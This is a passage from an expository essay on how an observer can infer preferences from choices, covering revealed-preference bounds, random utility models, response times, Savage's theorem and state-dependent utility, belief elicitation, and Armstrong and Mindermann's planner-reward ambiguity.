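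In 1982, Hal Varian turned this reasoning into a method, which *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) explains. For any bundle q, bought or not, the observer uses the data to find which bundles the agent must rank above q and which below it. An indifference curve through q, which joins the bundles the agent ranks equal to q, fits the data only if it runs through the gap between these two sets. With one or two purchases, the gap can be so wide that it barely constrains the curve, which critics hold against the whole approach. Purchases at new prices narrow the gap, and Crawford and De Rock state that it closes when the observed prices and quantities become completely dense.

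An observer who has seen only Ben's first two purchases can use the same reasoning to narrow down the third, when he has 14 to spend at prices of 1 and 2. He can afford up to seven kilos of beans. Buying more than four kilos would contradict his first purchase, because that bundle would have cost less than 10 in the first week, when he took (6,4), and he can still afford (6,4). Buying one kilo or less would contradict his second purchase, because he could have afforded that bundle in the second week, when he took (9,2), and (9,2) now costs only 13. If Ben is consistent, he will therefore buy more than one kilo of beans and at most four.

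He does buy four, the only purchase in the forecast range that settles the order of (6,4) and (9,2). If he had bought (8,3), the observer would have learned that he ranks it at least as high as (6,4) and above (9,2), but not how he ranks those two against each other. Bounds can thus give a useful forecast before they identify the ranking, and even a correct forecast may not identify it.

### Enough data to recover a ranking

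An observer can narrow the bounds by choosing what to offer. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) study an experimenter who offers a subject a growing series of pairs of options. At each stage, the experimenter may pick any ranking from a permitted class that fits the choices so far. They prove that, under three assumptions, these rankings converge to a single ranking. If the subject has a ranking in the class and always follows it, the limit is that ranking.

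The first assumption is that the options form a suitably regular continuous space, as bundles of goods and lotteries do. The second restricts the class of possible rankings. Each ranking must be continuous, so that a strict preference survives small enough changes to both options. It must also be *locally strict*, which means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x' and y', as close as one likes to x and y respectively, with x' strictly better than y'. This rules out thick indifference curves. The class must also be closed, so that if rankings in the class converge to some ranking, that ranking is in the class too. The third assumption is that the options offered come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that the experimenter eventually offers every pair formed from them.

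Chambers and colleagues show that convergence fails without closedness. Suppose the options are amounts between 0 and 1, and the subject prefers larger amounts. Under a rival hypothesis, 0 and 1 tie for the highest utility. Utility falls steeply from 0 to its lowest point at 1/k and rises from there. If the experiment never offers exactly 0, then after any number of trials the experimenter can pick k so large that 1/k is below every amount offered, and the rival fits every choice. As the trials continue, these rivals converge to a ranking in which 0 is as good as any other amount, so the experimenter never learns how the subject ranks 0. Assuming that more is better rules out all these rivals.

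A guarantee that holds only in the limit is of little use to an observer who has to stop after finitely many choices. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020), in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*, ask when finitely many choices can prove that an agent strictly prefers x to y, even if the agent was never offered that pair. For choices from pairs, continuity and monotonicity (more is better) are enough. Suppose Ben strictly prefers (6,4) to (9,2). By continuity, he also prefers some bundle slightly smaller than (6,4), say (5.9, 3.9), to some bundle slightly larger than (9,2), say (9.1, 2.1). If the pairs on offer become dense, the observer will eventually see him make such a choice. Monotonicity then places (6,4) above (5.9, 3.9) and (9.1, 2.1) above (9,2), so every continuous and monotone ranking that fits the choice puts (6,4) above (9,2).

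A weaker preference requires a closer test pair, and the observer may have to wait longer for one. If the agent is exactly indifferent, no test pair exists. Still, Kübler and colleagues prove that a large enough finite record lets the observer predict the choice from a randomly drawn pair with probability as close to 1 as desired. Under a stronger form of convexity, the observer can also predict choices from convex menus to any required accuracy.

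Purchases in a market are harder to use than choices from pairs, because prices determine which bundles compete. To identify preferences from purchases, Kübler and colleagues also need to assume that preferences are strictly convex and "Lipschitzian". The second condition means roughly that indifference curves that are close together in one place can't be disproportionately far apart in another. They show that the result depends on this condition and call that surprising, since no finite set of purchases can test whether preferences are Lipschitzian or strictly convex. So with enough data, an observer can prove that Ben prefers one bundle to another, given an assumption that the same data could never have contradicted.

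None of this shows where the tram falls in Ana's ranking. Her options are few and distinct, so continuity doesn't help, and the observer would have to see her choose from each pair. More generally, Chambers and colleagues note that if the menus miss a whole region of options, knowing the ranking elsewhere does not usually determine the ranking within that region.

All these results also require the same ranking to underlie every observed choice, but tastes may change while the observer collects data. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, models agents whose later preferences respond to what observers infer from their earlier behaviour, as when investors react to the market mood that their own trades reveal. The way the observer asks may matter too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) brings together 323 experiments in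 which people either chose between options or stated what the options were worth to them, and also examines data in which the same people did both. Predictions from the population's average preference were largely consistent with stable preferences plus noise, but predictions that also used each person's own stated valuation often were not. It therefore seems safer to assume stable preferences for groups than for a particular person.

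### When the same menu gets different answers

People often choose differently when they meet the same menu twice, which a single fixed ranking without ties cannot explain. In *random utility models*, a ranking is drawn from a probability distribution on each occasion, and the agent chooses the option on the menu that ranks highest. The distribution may describe one person's changing moods or the differences between people in a population. The observer sees how often each option is chosen from each menu and tries to recover the distribution from these frequencies.

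Knowing how often each option is chosen from every possible menu may not be enough to identify the rankings in a population. Suppose half the customers at a fruit stall rank apple first, then banana, cherries and dragonfruit, while the other half rank banana first, then apple, dragonfruit and cherries. At a second stall, half rank them apple, banana, dragonfruit, cherries, and half rank them banana, apple, cherries, dragonfruit. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) takes this example from Peter Fishburn. Whatever is in stock, each fruit has the same share of sales at both stalls. If apples or bananas are available, sales depend only on how customers rank those two. If both have run out, sales depend only on how customers rank cherries and dragonfruit. Customers at both stalls split evenly on each comparison. But those who prefer apples to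 bananas also prefer cherries to dragonfruit at the first stall, and dragonfruit to cherries at the second. Sales can't reveal this difference because no single choice depends on both comparisons.

Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1978 that two distributions of rankings give the same choice frequencies exactly when, for every option and every set of other options, they agree on the share of people who rank exactly that set above that option. We can therefore tell from sales that half the customers rank cherries third, behind apple and banana, but not how many rank apple first and cherries third, which is half at the first stall and nobody at the second. Caradonna and Turansick prove that all such ambiguity comes from swapping the lower parts of rankings that have the same set of options at the top. Repeated swaps of this kind can turn any distribution into any other with the same frequencies.

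*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) shows that choice data identify which rankings occur only when they also identify each ranking's share. An analyst can restore identification by ruling out some rankings in advance. But according to *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Chambers and Turansick), the fraction of all possible rankings that an identified model can admit falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows.

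Richer observations are a better remedy where they are available. At the fruit stalls, it would be enough to follow individual customers from a day with apples and bananas to a day with only cherries and dragonfruit. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the general point that joint choices across several menus can identify a distribution that the choice frequencies from each menu, taken separately, can't. But the customers have to keep their rankings between visits. If each customer draws a new ranking every day, following them adds nothing.

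Lotteries are another remedy. Suppose each customer can choose one of four coin tosses: apple or cherries, apple or dragonfruit, banana or cherries, banana or dragonfruit. A customer who maximises expected utility picks the toss that combines their favourite of apple and banana with their favourite of cherries and dragonfruit, so choices from this one menu are enough to distinguish the stalls. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices among lotteries identify the whole distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility.

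*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof, for money prizes, that choice frequencies identify the distribution of an agent's utilities. The proof sets the utility of the worst prize at 0 and of the best at 1. With one prize in between, only its utility u is unknown. The agent chooses between that prize for certain and a lottery that pays the best prize with probability t and the worst otherwise. Ignoring ties, the agent takes the lottery exactly when u is below t, so the frequency of that choice as t varies gives the entire distribution of u. With more prizes, choices between suitable pairs of lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the unknown utilities, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem these distributions determine the utilities' joint distribution.

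Lin then asks whether the distribution is still unique when people depart from expected utility, as many do in experiments. It is if everyone follows the theory of *disappointment aversion*, in which one extra number governs how much a person minds results worse than the lottery's overall value. Under *weighted expected utility*, a similarly modest extension, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. An analyst therefore needs to know which theory people follow to tell whether the frequencies identify their preferences.

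### Noise around a fixed preference

Applied economists more often assume that a person has one underlying utility for each option and that noise disturbs it from moment to moment. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options, even if a person chooses one of them more than half the time. That option's utility might usually be slightly higher than the other's but occasionally much lower, which would make its average utility lower.

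In their example, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, where α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The person takes the safe option whenever α is below 1, which is 60 per cent of the time, yet the gamble's utility is higher by about 0.05 on average. This comparison of averages is somewhat suspect because it depends on the scale. If we instead value the gamble by the certain payment the person would find equally good, its average value over the same range of α is about 0.88, which is less than the safe option's 1. The example therefore doesn't establish that the person prefers the gamble, but it shows that defining an "underlying preference" requires a scale on which to average, and how often the person chooses each option doesn't determine that scale.

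A study's findings can depend on its assumptions about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a data set that favoured alternatives to expected utility when analysts assumed equally variable noise across choices, but gave no reason to abandon expected utility when they let the variability differ. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf 2026) measures how much such assumptions contribute to an estimate, using a survey on restoring streams, forests and bird populations damaged by acid rain in the southern Appalachians. A conventional model with an assumed noise distribution valued one set of improvements at $49 per household. When Banzhaf dropped that distribution and allowed only as much departure from GARP as the answers required, the value could lie anywhere between $44 and $210.

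The errors in Banzhaf's model averaged about $0.75, against about $75 in the conventional model, and 97 per cent of the observations fit without any error. The conventional estimate is therefore consistent with the choices but lies near the bottom of the range they allow. Banzhaf's range also assumes that errors are as small as possible. He notes that if errors could be any size, any utility function would fit and the range would have no limits.

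### Response times

How long people take to decide may provide some of the missing information. In experiments, people answer easy questions faster than hard ones, whether they are judging which of two numbers is larger or which of two colours they prefer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore assume that people choose faster when the utility difference between the options at that moment is larger, whichever option it favours, but they don't need to know how much faster.

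Suppose someone chooses x over y with probability p. Let F_x(t) be the share of the x choices made by time t, and F_y(t) the share of the y choices. The person's average utility for x is at least as high as for y if, at every t,

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_x(t).

The criterion requires x to be chosen at least as often as y within every time limit, whether one second, two seconds or any other. Quick choices come from large differences, so if x meets this condition, large differences favour x at least as often as they favour y, whatever counts as large, and the average difference can't favour y. In the gamble example, the fastest choices all go to the gamble but the safe option is chosen more often overall, so the criterion doesn't settle which is preferred. That seems right, because the answer in that example changed with the scale.

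If the noise is symmetric, response times also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. Suppose the person usually picks z over x, but slowly, and usually picks z over y, but quickly. Then z is only a little better than x and much better than y, so x is better than y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues measure speed by the time at which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the z choices have occurred, where p is the probability of choosing z from the pair. If the person picks z 80 per cent of the time, this is the 25th percentile of the response times for z. Symmetric noise makes the difference in value between z and the other option exceed twice its average exactly as often as it falls below zero, so this percentile is the response time for twice the average difference. A longer time therefore means a smaller average difference.

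The method relies on response speed reflecting strength of preference and little else. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that it tolerates independent disturbances to response times. It could mislead if people chose one kind of option on impulse, because an observer would mistake their haste for a strong preference. Difficult tasks pose another problem, because errors in them are often faster than correct answers. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) note this in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* and adapt their own method to allow for it.

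Echenique and colleagues use decision times to estimate preferences numerically. They score each choice between two options as +1 or −1 and divide the average score by the average time. If someone nearly always chooses x over y, and chooses x over z equally often but takes twice as long, the ratio is twice as large for the first pair. They tested the approach on an experiment in which subjects chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, fitting each subject's preferences to 100 choices and predicting 40 others. The predictions were wrong 6 per cent of the time on average, less often than those of a model fitted to choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the idea to machine learning, treating faster answers as a sign of stronger preference when training reward models, which learn from people's comparisons how to score outputs.

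Including response times changed the estimated preferences as well as the predictions. In the experiment on rewards, it made subjects appear more patient, giving later rewards more weight relative to immediate ones. Echenique and colleagues consider these estimates more credible because the model that produced them predicts better. That is a reasonable ground for preferring them, but good predictions of this experiment's choices can't rule out another explanation of the response times that would imply a different degree of patience.

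## Telling what an agent wants from what it believes

Ben knows what he is getting when he buys six kilos of rice, so his purchases show how he ranks bundles. Ana's choice to take the train on wet mornings is harder to interpret, because it depends on what she believes about the cycle path as well as what she likes.

Hausman (2000) argues on grounds like these in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Berneman (2016) illustrates the argument in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* with an investor who buys one stock rather than another. Her purchase shows that she prefers high returns only if she believes her stock will return more. If she believes it will return less, the same purchase shows that she prefers low returns. Given suitable beliefs, any choices are consistent with any preferences.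 Hausman grants that choices reveal preferences to someone who already knows the agent's beliefs, but that person needs some way to learn them.

Zambrano (2004) proves a version of this claim in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*. Suppose an observer records each day whether a man carries an umbrella and whether it rains. The man's utility is 1 if he carries it in the rain or leaves it at home in sunshine, and 0 otherwise. If he thinks the probability of rain is 3/4 on days he carries the umbrella and 1/4 on all other days, then he maximises expected utility every day, whatever is in the record. The opposite utilities fit the same record if we also swap the two probabilities.

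Such beliefs are absurd, since they follow the man's own actions and ignore the weather. Zambrano shows that ruling them out can make the theory testable. If the observer knows that the man thinks the order of wet and dry days carries no information, and that he starts out unsure how often it rains, his beliefs must settle down over time, and a fixed utility function cannot explain every pattern of umbrella carrying. Zambrano also cites Larry Epstein's point that an observer can test the theory by seeing an agent choose from at least two menus while holding the same beliefs. Leonard Savage's classic answer to Hausman's problem, published in 1954, relies on a great many such choices.

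### Savage's theorem

Savage described each option as an *act*, which assigns an outcome to every possible *state* of the world. In another invented example, Clara is on holiday and ranks bets on tomorrow's weather. The states are rain and shine, and "10 if it rains, otherwise nothing" is an act. Savage assumed that an agent ranks every assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could ever perform. He proved that if the ranking satisfies his axioms, there are a probability p and a utility function u such that the agent ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when

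Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s. According to the theorem, only one p will do, and u is fixed except for its zero and its unit. In Clara's case, the main axioms require the following:

- She can rank any two acts, and her ranking contains no cycles.
- If two acts have the same outcome in the rain, her ranking of them depends only on their outcomes in sunshine.
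- If she prefers 10 to nothing, she also prefers 10 to nothing when it rains, unless she treats rain as impossible.
- If she would rather bet on rain than on shine when the prize is 10, she would also rather do so when it is 100.
- There are at least two outcomes between which she is not indifferent.

The other axioms are more technical. One requires that the states can be divided finely enough to give every probability an exact value.

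The axiom about prizes lets the observer measure beliefs. If Clara is indifferent between winning 10 when it rains and winning 10 when a card drawn from a hundred is numbered 50 or lower, the observer infers that she gives rain a probability of 0.5. The observer can then use bets with known probabilities to measure utility. If she is indifferent between 40 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, her utility for 40 is halfway between her utilities for nothing and 100. With enough consistent choices, the observer therefore seems able to infer both what she believes and what she wants.

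### Two models of the same bets

Suppose Clara is indifferent between a bet that pays 10 if it rains and one that pays 10 if it shines. In the *even-odds model*, she gives rain and shine a probability of 0.5 each, and money is worth the same to her in both. But Clara is at the seaside, where there is little to spend money on in the rain. In the *rainy model*, she gives rain a probability of 0.8, and money is worth a quarter as much to her when it rains. As a fraction of what 10 is worth to her in sunshine, the bet on rain is then worth 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 and the bet on shine 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so she is again indifferent.

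The two models predict the same choices for every other bet as well. If an act pays r in the rain and s in sunshine, its expected utility is 0.5u(r) + 0.5u(s) under the even-odds model. Under the rainy model, it is 0.8 × ¼u(r) + 0.2u(s), which equals 0.2u(r) + 0.2u(s). The second value is always 0.4 times the first, so both models rank all acts in the same order.

New evidence doesn't help tell the two models apart either. Suppose the barometer falls before 90 per cent of wet days and 30 per cent of dry ones, and this evening it falls. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain rises to 0.75 in the even-odds model and to about 0.92 in the rainy model. In the even-odds model, the bet on rain is now worth three times as much as the bet on shine (0.75 against 0.25). The ratio is the same in the rainy model, because a quarter of 0.92 is about 0.23, three times the remaining 0.08. Any evidence multiplies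 the odds of rain by the same factor in both models, as long as its probability before wet days is the same in both, and so is its probability before dry ones.

The models make different predictions if someone tells Clara the true odds, which are even, and she adopts them. In the even-odds model she remains indifferent. In the rainy model she now values the bet on shine four times as highly as the bet on rain, because 0.5 × 1 is four times 0.5 × ¼. The announcement replaces her old odds, whereas Bayes' rule would have multiplied them by a likelihood ratio. We could treat the announcement as evidence too, but then the models would disagree about its strength, because it would have to count heavily against rain in the rainy model and not at all in the even-odds model. We can therefore predict from Clara's bets how she will rank bets after ordinary evidence, but not how she will rank them after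 someone corrects her beliefs.

Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general rule. Suppose a probability p and a utility function u fit an agent's ranking, and let q be any other probability that is positive in every state. If we replace p with q and multiply the utility of every outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s), all expected utilities stay the same. An observer could therefore model everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms as believing that all states are equally likely, however differently they bet. Savage's uniqueness claim is mathematically correct because it covers only utility functions that are the same in every state. His axioms guarantee that such a function fits the agent's ranking, but they can't show that it describes what the agent wants.

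This problem is worse for beliefs than for preferences. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by one positive number doesn't change the order of the outcomes in that state, the relative sizes of the gaps between them, or the agent's attitude to risk. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify desires, except in states the agent seems to treat as impossible, but leave beliefs essentially unidentified. Choices also don't identify how utilities compare between states. Clara's bets show how she ranks sums of money in the rain and how she ranks them in sunshine, but not how much 10 in the rain is worth to her compared with 10 in sunshine.

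### Mr Smith and the operation

The game theorist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter. In the version of his example used by Baccelli (2015) in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. If she lives, the utility to him of an amount x is x. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change this utility.

| If she dies, Mr Smith would | Utility of x in that case | What his bets show |
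|---|---|---|
| become more cautious | √x | The event he prefers to bet on depends on the prize |
| give up worldly goods | −x | He would rather not win money if she dies |
| stop caring about anything | the same for every x | He seems certain that she will live |
| enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | He seems to think her survival twice as likely as her death |

Suppose the cautious Mr Smith gives his wife an even chance of surviving. With a prize of 100, he prefers a bet on an event that has a probability of one in ten and can happen only if she lives (worth 0.1 × 100 = 10) to a bet on her death (worth 0.5 × √100 = 5). With a prize of 9, he prefers the bet on her death (worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5) to the other bet (worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms, so the observer has a warning. But if his wife's death would instead make Mr Smith stop caring about anything,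 or enjoy everything half as much, his bets would satisfy every axiom, and the observer would derive a precise but wrong probability from them.

Savage replied that the outcomes were badly described, and that "50" should be split into two different outcomes, "50 and she has died" and "50 and she has lived". Baccelli objects that this rules out state-dependent utility by definition, when economists who study insurance, for example, need to allow for it. Splitting the outcomes also introduces acts that give Mr Smith "50 and she has lived" in states where she has died. In his reply to Aumann, quoted in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025), Savage admitted that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

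Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know. In Tsakas's version of the story, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. All the models that fit her insurance choices predict further insurance choices equally well, but they may give different predictions about whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Baccelli describes theorists who give up on beliefs and estimate only the product of probability and utility for each outcome in each state. That is reasonable for an observer who wants to rank bets of a familiar kind, but it doesn't help one who wants to consult Mr Smith, who may be a surgeon, about his wife's chances.

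### Finding the missing comparison

In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding hypothetical preferences to the data. The observer asks Clara to suppose that rain has a probability of one half and to rank bets on that basis. If she values the bet on shine four times as highly as the bet on rain, money must be worth a quarter as much to her in the rain as in the shine, and her actual bets then imply that she gives rain a probability of 0.8. This works only if she reasons with the odds she was told to suppose. The observer can't confirm that from her answers, because the same rescaling of probabilities and utilities applies to them. Baccelli reports a proof that rankings under one supposed set of odds are not enough to identify beliefs uniquely.

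An earlier theorem by Karni and Schmeidler therefore also requires Clara to compare prospects in which the odds differ, such as "10 and rain" for certain with "10 and sunshine" for certain. If these comparisons rank the prizes within each state as her bets do, the two together identify her beliefs. The method can also distinguish a Mr Smith who thinks his wife can't die from one to whom nothing would matter if she did, although it can't determine how likely the second man thinks her death is. But nobody could offer Clara a choice between "10 and rain" and "10 and sunshine". Baccelli argues that every complete solution needs preferences like these, which choices can't reveal, at least when the agent can't influence the events.

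Jacques Drèze worked from 1961 on cases where the agent can influence which state occurs. An archer who will receive 100 for missing a target can miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks he is. But if he tries to hit the target when a hit and a miss pay the same, he would rather be in the state where he has hit it. An observer can raise the payment for a miss until he no longer tries to affect the result. This gives, roughly speaking, payments that are equally good to him in the two states, which is the comparison missing from Clara's bets.

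Drèze's approach can't help with Mr Smith, who has no influence over the operation. Influence isn't always enough either, because effort can lower the agent's utility in ways the observer may not see. Baccelli gives an example of an act that pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. An agent who values money at its face amount and gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 values this act the same as a certain 25. So does an agent who works to improve the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, but for whom the effort reduces the utility of each amount to its square root. The expected utility is then 5, which is the square root of 25. If the lost utility and the improved probabilities offset each other like this for every act, the agent's bets satisfy Savage's axioms and the observer can't detect the effort from them.

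Tsakas has a more recent solution that requires neither hypothetical preferences nor influence. Suppose the paralysed man takes part in a drug trial. His wife knows that he had an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, but not which he received. The observer offers her bets on whether he received the drug. Some bets count only if he recovers, and others only if he doesn't. Within each set of bets, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so differences in what money is worth to her no longer distort the result.

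In Tsakas's example, the wife gives a probability of 0.8 that her husband received the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 if he doesn't. Let x be her probability that he recovers. Her overall probability that he received the drug must be one half, so 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5 and x is 0.25. Her probability that he received the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing this by the one-half chance of a placebo gives 0.10, her probability that he would recover without the drug.

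She is also indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her whether or not he recovered would conclude that she gave him a 90 per cent chance of recovery. The two figures are compatible only if money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The numbers are invented, so they show how large the error could be but not how large it usually is.

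Like the announcement to Clara, the method works because it brings in a probability from outside the agent's bets. It also assumes that the wife accepts that the odds in the trial were even, doesn't care which treatment her husband received once she knows whether he has recovered, and thinks a placebo doesn't change his chances of recovery. Tsakas acknowledges that her choices can't test any of these assumptions. They are still much easier to believe than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers. The method also suggests a qualification to Baccelli's argument, since an observer can do without preferences that go beyond choice by accepting assumptions that choices can't test.

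### Paying people to report their beliefs

Experimenters often pay people to report their beliefs honestly. Many of their methods resemble one that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak introduced in 1964 to find out what a gamble is worth to someone. The person names the lowest price they would accept for the gamble, and a random draw then sets the offer. If the offer is at least that high, they sell at the offered price. Naming a false price can't improve the offer, and it may lead them to sell the gamble when they would rather keep it, or keep it when they would rather sell.

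To apply this to beliefs, the experimenter asks Clara for her probability of rain, r, and draws a number z at random between 0 and 1. If z is at least r, she gets a lottery ticket that wins 10 with probability z. Otherwise she gets a bet that wins 10 if it rains. If she reports too low a probability, she may get a ticket worse than the bet on rain, and if she reports too high a probability, she may miss a better ticket. An honest report is therefore best, provided that 10 is worth the same to her whether or not it rains.

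In the rainy model, Clara believes that rain has a probability of 0.8, and the bet on rain is worth 0.2. The ticket pays in any weather, so it is worth z × (0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 1), or 0.4z. The two are equally good when z is 0.5, so she reports 0.5, as she does in the even-odds model. Tsakas shows that another popular method, the quadratic scoring rule, has the same defect. It pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the report's error. In both methods, reporting a probability amounts to choosing from a menu of bets, and Clara would make the same choice from every such menu under either model.

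Supporters of a candidate tend to report a higher chance that their candidate will win than opponents do, and researchers often attribute the difference to wishful thinking. Tsakas suggests that part of it may arise because money is worth more to people if their side wins, for instance because they would move abroad after a defeat and could buy less there. If so, standard methods overestimate the bias.

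### Other ways to represent the same ranking

So far we have assumed that Clara has probabilities and utilities of some kind and uses them to maximise expected utility. Savage's theorem shows only that her ranking is the one such an agent would have. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

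Meacham and Weisberg imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but doesn't change his preferences, by which they mean his dispositions to act. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes that a certain plan would do so, yet he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Some philosophers would say that the story is impossible, because a state that never leads Holmes to endanger Adler can't be a desire to endanger her. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on a claim about how desire and action are connected, which the theorem doesn't supply.

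Meacham and Weisberg see two ways to link the theorem's probabilities and utilities to a person's beliefs and desires. The first is to claim that they match as a matter of fact, but the evidence is against this. People give in to temptations they know are bad for them, and many who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. The second is to say that they match by definition. Meacham and Weisberg consider this uninteresting, because the theorem was supposed to be about the beliefs and desires that people ordinarily talk about. The old probabilities and utilities still predict Holmes's choices, as they do for the person whose "operating system" is faulty.

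Lyle Zynda, whose argument Meacham and Weisberg also discuss, gave an alternative in which the agent's degrees of belief are not probabilities. It replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that impossible events score 1 and certain events score 10. In the even-odds model, Clara would believe in rain and in shine to degree 5.5 each. These add up to 11, although one of the two is certain to happen and "rain or shine" therefore scores 10. If she multiplies each utility by b − 1 instead of by p, every act's value is nine times what it was, so her ranking is unchanged.

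One reply is that b is only another scale for the same beliefs, which seems right as far as predictions go. Both scales put events in the same order of likelihood, and if someone tells Clara that the odds are even, she will make the same choices on either scale. Zynda's example therefore doesn't create the difficulty that the rainy model does. But it does undermine the argument that a person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability because their preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. The same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break those laws. A defender could add that the simpler representation is more likely to be true, but this would be a further premise.

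An observer's results also depend on how the observer describes the states and outcomes. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, cite a proof that a ranking of acts fits expected utility under some choice of states and outcomes as long as it is complete, free of cycles and responsive to better outcomes. An apparent violation of the theory may therefore mean that the agent divides up the possibilities differently from the observer. They start from instructions in the agent's own language, such as "if the price is below 600, buy, otherwise do nothing", and derive the states and outcomes from how the agent ranks these instructions. Their method can accommodate an agent who reacts differently to two descriptions of the same event, but it does not produce a unique set of states and outcomes.

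Even complete knowledge of someone's beliefs may not be enough to identify what they want. Berneman imagines an investor who wants high returns and believes that a soybean fund will return more than a mutual fund, but buys the mutual fund because of a slip or a strong emotion. An observer who knew exactly what she believed would wrongly conclude from her purchase that she prefers lower returns.

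## Telling an agent's goals from its mistakes

A single slip like the investor's has little effect on what we infer from a long record of choices. But people also repeat mistakes, and a mistake someone makes every time looks the same in that record as a preference.

Suppose Dan smokes after dinner when he is alone and never when his daughter visits. He may enjoy smoking and hide it from her, or he may want to quit and lack the willpower when he is alone. His behaviour is the same in both cases, but a friend who wants to help him should buy him cigarettes in the first case and hide them in the second.

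### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent by a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in the paper's model knows the environment and the whole policy, so the observer can already predict everything Dan does and would learn nothing by watching him longer.

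They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Dan's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, though it does rule out some planners, such as one that always returns a policy of never smoking.

Suppose, in a smaller case, that Dan is always alone and has one of two goals, to smoke or to abstain. A planner assigns an action to each goal, so there are four possible planners: one assigns the action that matches his goal, one assigns the opposite, one always assigns smoking and one always assigns abstaining. He smokes in four of the eight pairs of planner and goal, and in two of those his goal is to abstain. So an observer who starts out thinking the eight pairs equally likely learns nothing about his goal from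 seeing him smoke.

Even a fully rational agent's behaviour can fit several reward functions, but an observer can resolve the ambiguity that matters by watching the agent in enough different environments. If the observer does not know the agent's planner, new environments may not help, because the planner could ignore the reward in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs from the policy alone. Dan's policy is to smoke when he is by himself and abstain when his daughter visits.

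| Planner | Reward for what he does | Reward for the other action | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns his policy | 0 | 0 | He wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | He does the wrong thing every time |

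Rubinstein and Salant's person with the faulty "operating system" resembles the anti-greedy pair. Reversing both signs also leaves behaviour unchanged on a sensible account of Dan, so the problem isn't limited to silly pairs. If Dan wants to give up smoking and has weak self-control, he behaves just like a man who wants to smoke as much as possible and whose planner treats every reward as its negative.

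### What a wrong guess can cost

Now suppose a machine has to act on Dan's behalf. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the reward it is expected to earn and the most that any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. If any reward function might be the right one, then whatever policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

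Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it a regret at least half as large as the maximum possible. Suppose the machine decides once whether to buy cigarettes for Dan, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The largest possible regret is then 2. A machine that always buys them could have a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever version of Dan it serves. No other policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

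As with the two Anas, we can't learn from the record the odds that would improve on this, because the probability of Dan's behaviour given a goal depends on how likely each planner is.

### Does simplicity help?

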